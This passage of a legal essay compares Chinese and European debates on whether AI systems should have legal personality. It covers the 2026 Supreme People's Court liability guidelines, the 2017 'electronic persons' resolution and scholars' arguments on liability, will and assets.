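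The Supreme People's Court has since been more explicit about who answers for harm. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court's guidelines of September 2026 do not treat AI itself as a responsible legal actor. Responsibility falls on those who develop, provide or use a system. Unless existing law provides otherwise, ordinary fault liability applies, so the injured person normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault. Judges are to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, and how well those involved could foresee and control the risk. A machine's independence therefore helps to determine how much a human should have foreseen, whereas Yang's copyright argument used it as a reason to consider making the machine an owner.

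This differs from the development Yang predicted. Chinese product liability law holds producers liable for defects even without fault, so an algorithm liability that grew out of it could be strict. The court preferred fault as the default to avoid discouraging a young industry. A case in its March 2026 report illustrates the effect. A generative AI service made an error, but the court found no infringement because the developer had taken proper care and the plaintiff had suffered no actual harm.

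The new guidelines also assign disclosure duties differently from Yang. Parties who use AI to prepare court filings must disclose this and check every law and case they cite. A developer who denies copyright infringement may have to produce evidence about training data and how the model operates. Yang's strictest duty, full publication, applied to the software that courts use.

The guidelines are a policy document, not legislation, and tell courts how to apply existing law. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026), the court's formal judicial interpretations are meant to last a long time and are often slow to draft, so a policy document suited AI better. The drafters consulted local courts, government departments, industry and selected scholars, but not the general public. Yang would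 have given the public a right to challenge the courts' algorithms.

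## The European proposal and the Chinese debate

The best-known official proposal to hold a machine itself liable for the harm it causes came from Europe. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the European Commission to draft legislation on robots. The Commission could refuse the request but had to give reasons, according to Parliament's press release (2017).

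### Electronic persons as one option among six

Members of Parliament started from a premise close to Yang's, that the more autonomous robots become, the less they are simple tools of a manufacturer, owner or user. They were concerned about compensation, because a person injured by a robot that makes its own decisions may be unable to show which human caused the harm or could have prevented it. Even so, Parliament noted that, at least for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

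For the longer term it gave the Commission six options to consider, five of which concern money and records:

- Producers or owners would take out compulsory insurance, as they do for cars.
- A compensation fund would pay where the insurance did not.
- Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund could have their own liability limited.
- There could be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category, with a single contribution or regular ones.
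- A registration number would let anyone dealing with a robot look up its fund and the limits of its liability for property damage.

The sixth option was to make "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" electronic persons in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they cause. The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

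Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist, breaking the cyclist's leg and wrecking the bicycle. Under the first five options, the cyclist looks up the robot's number and claims from the insurer or the fund. Parliament opposed restricting compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a machine had caused it, so such a limit could apply to the bicycle but not to the leg. Under the sixth option, the robot itself would owe the compensation. But the resolution mentions no assets for electronic persons apart from the insurance and the funds, so the cyclist could sue the robot but would have no additional source of compensation.

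Electronic personhood was also far more controversial than the resolution as a whole. The minutes in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017) record that Parliament adopted the full text by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Two identical amendments, apparently to delete the sixth option, failed by only 285 votes to 313, with 20 abstentions. If 15 members had switched sides, the result would have been reversed. Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives a different result for the full text, 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions. According to the minutes, this was the result of a separate vote on the word "strictly" in a passage about existing liability rules. The press release gives the same figures as the minutes.

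### The open letter and what followed

Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg socialist responsible for the text, said in the plenary debate that robots were not to be equated with humans, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. Many specialists still thought the idea dangerous. In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). The Commission was then drafting its first AI strategy, and Nevejans explained in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* that it might include legal personality for autonomous robots. More than 150 experts had signed by mid-April, according to Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (2018), and UP' Magazine later counted 220 signatories.

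The signatories called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". According to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, they objected that Parliament had relied on science fiction and "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how they learn. This objection was stronger in 2018 than it is now that AI systems carry out long tasks by themselves. But the unpredictability of machines does not necessarily justify electronic personhood, since it may equally be a reason to make manufacturers insure them.

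The signatories also objected to two legal models for robots. If robots had the status of human beings, they would acquire human rights, which the signatories thought would violate the rights of actual humans. Robots with the status of companies would need people to represent and direct them. This is a serious problem for a robot that is supposed to act alone, but less so for Yang's copyright proposal, in which an agent acts for the AI.

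The EU then chose to hold people and companies liable. In October 2020 Parliament recommended making the operators of high-risk AI liable for damage, as The Nomad Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators* reports, and stated that AI systems did not need legal personality. The same day, in a separate resolution on intellectual property, it called legal personality for AI inappropriate, partly because it could weaken human creators' incentives. Parliament had rejected an idea very similar to Yang's two years before his paper appeared. In September 2022 the Commission proposed updating the EU's 1985 product liability rules for the digital age, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability MEPs adopt their position*. The resulting directive, adopted in 2024, covers software as a product.

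### How Yang's proposal differs

The comparison here is not Yang's own, and whether he has ever discussed the European proposal has not been checked. Parliament was worried about victims who cannot find anyone to pay them, while Yang's 2022 paper is about works that have no obvious owner. As described, the European robot would be an electronic person with a duty to pay for damage but no income of its own, while Yang's AI would be a fictional subject with rights that earn money but no stated duty to pay for harm.

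The two definitions also cover different machines. The European Parliament's definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support" and treats learning from experience as optional. Yang requires robots to be able to learn but not to have a body. A program that writes poems is therefore a central example for Yang but falls outside the European definition.

Some Chinese scholars presented the European plan as firmer than it was. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the Status of AI as a Civil Subject"), writes that Parliament's legal affairs committee had passed a resolution saying the most sophisticated robots should be electronic persons. Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("An Analysis of the Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots"), says a May 2016 draft gave such robots copyright. Guo quotes the adopted text correctly, as an option to explore, but still cites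 it as one sign that the world's largest economies are inclined to recognise AI as a subject.

### Does a legal subject need a will?

Guo's "electronic person" is a machine or system with features of human intelligence and some autonomy. Guo would judge its mental abilities from its behaviour, without first explaining how they arise. A driverless car that waits at a red light and avoids pedestrians displays perception, judgement and decision, much as a human driver does. This test is useful because courts can apply it, since they cannot look inside human minds either. But a car can stop at a red light without understanding that it has a duty to stop.

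Feng Jie (2019), a law lecturer at Tianjin University of Commerce, makes this difference central in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("A Jurisprudential Reflection on the Status of AI as a Legal Subject"). Feng argues that a legal subject must be able to understand what it ought to do, as well as the consequences of its actions. A chimpanzee that is beaten for taking another's banana may stop doing so, but it has learned only that taking bananas leads to a beating. In Feng's view, a robot that adjusts to rewards and penalties is in the same position. Companies qualify because human beings act for them and the law attributes those acts to the company.

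Feng's comparison with chimpanzees is less convincing now, because a current language model can explain why a rule exists, distinguish it from a habit and apply it to a new case, none of which a chimpanzee can do. Feng could reply that the model is only imitating understanding convincingly, but would then need a way to distinguish the imitation from real understanding.

Shi's more basic objection to requiring human mental qualities is that people who cannot manage their own affairs are legal subjects too. Feng could answer that guardians act for them, as managers act for companies. But a legislature could also appoint someone to act for an AI, as Yang proposes. That leaves Feng's claim that doing so would not benefit humans.

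Yang Lixin reaches the same conclusion as Feng without relying on what machines can do. As Shi summarises this view, a robot cannot have real legal personality because it lacks a human body and brain, even if it has some consciousness, a will of its own and an independent role in society. It has only an "artificial quasi-personality" (人工类人格) and remains a legal object. This rule is easy to apply, and better software would not change the result. However, companies have legal personality without having bodies, so lacking a body cannot by itself explain why a machine should be excluded.

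Sun's answer varies with the stage of AI development. Early AI is a tool, so the tool theory is enough. In the next stage, legal status depends on whether humans control the machine. Sun takes this idea from the scholar Wu Handong, who wrote that robots controlled by people or companies do not yet qualify as subjects. Sun infers that a robot outside such control might qualify. In the last stage, the law may create a legal fiction for robots that are self-aware and can express intentions. This sequence lets the law change gradually, but it could reward a developer for losing control of a product.

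Sun also expects autonomous robots to become subjects of particular rights first, such as copyright. Yang's proposal is similar, but Sun's would in effect give the benefits to the public domain, while Yang wants rules for dividing them among those who developed, financed and managed the AI.

Yang requires less than Feng or Sun on the question of will. His fictional subject must learn and decide for itself, but it need not be conscious or understand its duties. He appeals to human experience and feeling when discussing authority over people, not copyright ownership.

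### Is legal status only a useful device?

Xu Zhongyuan, whom Yang cited in 2020, probably holds the position closest to his. According to Shi's summary, Xu would give AI an "instrumental personality" (工具性人格) so that it can serve people better. The German Civil Code recognised companies for human purposes, without implying that they had any moral standing, and Xu thinks a legislature could do the same for AI. Shi adds that treating companies as legal persons has not harmed anyone's dignity. This is a good reply to the fear that recognising machines would degrade humans, but it does not show that recognition would be useful.

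Guo offers a practical use for electronic personhood. A care robot detects that household supplies are low and orders expensive replacements, which the person in its care considers a waste of money. If the robot is an object, Guo says, that person bears the whole cost and will trust the robot less. If it is an electronic person, the law can treat it as an agent. Under the Chinese rules on agency, a purchase beyond the agent's authority generally does not bind the person represented, unless that person approves it or the seller had good reason to rely on the agent. The seller can then claim against the agent, but the robot has no bank account. A simple right to cancel such orders would protect the customer just as well.

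Opponents say that people always end up paying, however a robot is held liable. Sun's survey of the debate includes the legal scholar Zheng Ge's argument that this makes a robot's legal personality superfluous. Feng explains why companies are different. The law limits what shareholders can lose, gives a company's creditors first claim on its assets, and stops investors from simply withdrawing their money. These rules make it easier to invest and trade. Anyone who wants to make AI a legal subject should be able to name comparable benefits.

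Yang answers that the fiction would help to divide the benefits from AI's works, which places him with Xu and Guo on this point. However, his texts on legal status are about allocating income and credit, while the wider debate is mostly about liability. An ordinary company set up by the developer and the investors could divide the income in the same way.

Shi thinks that legal status for AI is feasible but not urgent. Copyright law doesn't need it, as Shi argued in 2018, and product liability and insurance can deal with driverless cars. In 2019 Shi apparently knew of no scholar who wanted to address driverless accidents by making the car a legal subject.

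Shi also provides rare evidence of how other scholars have read Yang. Shi places him among the supporters of legal status and cites his 2018 paper, *人工智能对知识产权法的挑战* ("The Challenge of AI to Intellectual Property Law"), for the idea of giving intelligent robots a "virtual personality" (虚拟人格). If Shi read it correctly, Yang had a version of his proposal at least four years before the 2022 paper. But Shi gives it only half a sentence and does not report Yang's reasons, so it is unclear from the citation whether this "virtual personality" was limited to intellectual property. Feng and Liu Yanhong, who both wrote about AI personality in the same year, do not cite Yang.

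### Could a machine own anything to pay with?

Feng answers that robots own nothing to begin with, so humans have to pay for the damage. If owners, users or producers pay directly, the robot is simply their tool. If they set up a fund, the fund pays, and it can itself be a legal person. If they buy insurance, policyholders share the cost. None of these arrangements requires the robot to be a legal subject. Feng allows one exception, for a robot that can profit from its own operations.

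Shi shows how a robot could have assets. Every robot would leave the factory with compulsory liability insurance, which would serve as its starting assets, much like a company's registered capital. Its owner would hold its earnings, but they would be available to pay for any harm it caused. The insurance would pay first, to protect the owner's investment. After a payout the owner could insure the robot again, but if insurers refused, the robot would have to stop transacting. An owner who let it continue uninsured would be jointly liable for everything it did.

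If a robot with 500,000 yuan of insurance cover and 100,000 yuan in earnings causes an injury costing 700,000 yuan, the insurer pays 500,000 and the earnings cover another 100,000, leaving the victim 100,000 short. If the owner spent the earnings before the accident, the victim is 200,000 short, because Shi lets owners dispose of the robot's property and proposes no safeguard against this. Under ordinary product liability, the producer of a defective robot would owe the full 700,000. Legal status can therefore leave victims worse off unless the insurance cover is high, which is also the strongest argument against the European option.

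Yang's AI would fit Feng's exception because it could earn royalties. But Yang does not set aside any of that money for injured people, and the agent, the developer and the investors might take most of it. His texts therefore support the view that a machine could own assets, but not that it could pay its own debts.

### False problems, and the debate in 2026

Liu Yanhong rejects the terms of this debate and disputes two of the examples used in it. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot. Guo lists Sophia as a precedent, but Liu calls the grant a publicity stunt by a state where women were not yet allowed to drive alone. Feng mentions the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015 as an example of the dangers of AI, but Liu points out that the machine was merely automated and no more able to think for itself than a tractor.

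Liu's best argument is a set of practical questions that supporters of AI personality rarely answer. If a developer takes an AI's work, can the AI go to court on its own? Do programmers need its consent before they change its code? Can anyone still own it? Shi's answer to the last question is that the robot remains its owner's property. Yang can answer the first by pointing to the agent, but the agent might work for the developer the AI would have to sue. Yang does not discuss consent to code changes.

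Liu was wrong to dismiss copyright in AI output as a false problem, since Chinese courts have had to decide real disputes about it. But the courts decided them by looking for a human contribution, which supports Liu's wider claim that the difficulty is in applying old rules to new situations. The Supreme People's Court took the same approach to liability in its guidelines of September 2026.

By November 2026 the question was still open in theory, but there was little sign that the law would change. Beijing News's *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026) summarises a speech by Pan Weijiang, dean of the law school at Beihang University, at a conference in Beijing. Pan said that legal subjects need not be human and that the category mainly serves to attribute responsibility, which has no necessary connection with intelligence. But he considered legal status for AI premature, and recommended treating AI as an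 object for now, under product liability and rules graded by risk. At the same conference Yu Fei, a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, said that innovators should bear liability in proportion to their conduct and their ability to control the technology.

Pan thus accepts Xu and Guo's premise but agrees with Feng about what the law should do now. If the category of legal subject exists to attribute responsibility, the law would need to change only if holding producers and users liable had stopped working, not merely because machines had become more intelligent. Yang could accept Pan's account of what legal subjects are for, but he would have to show a similar failure in copyright, where courts have so far found human or corporate owners.
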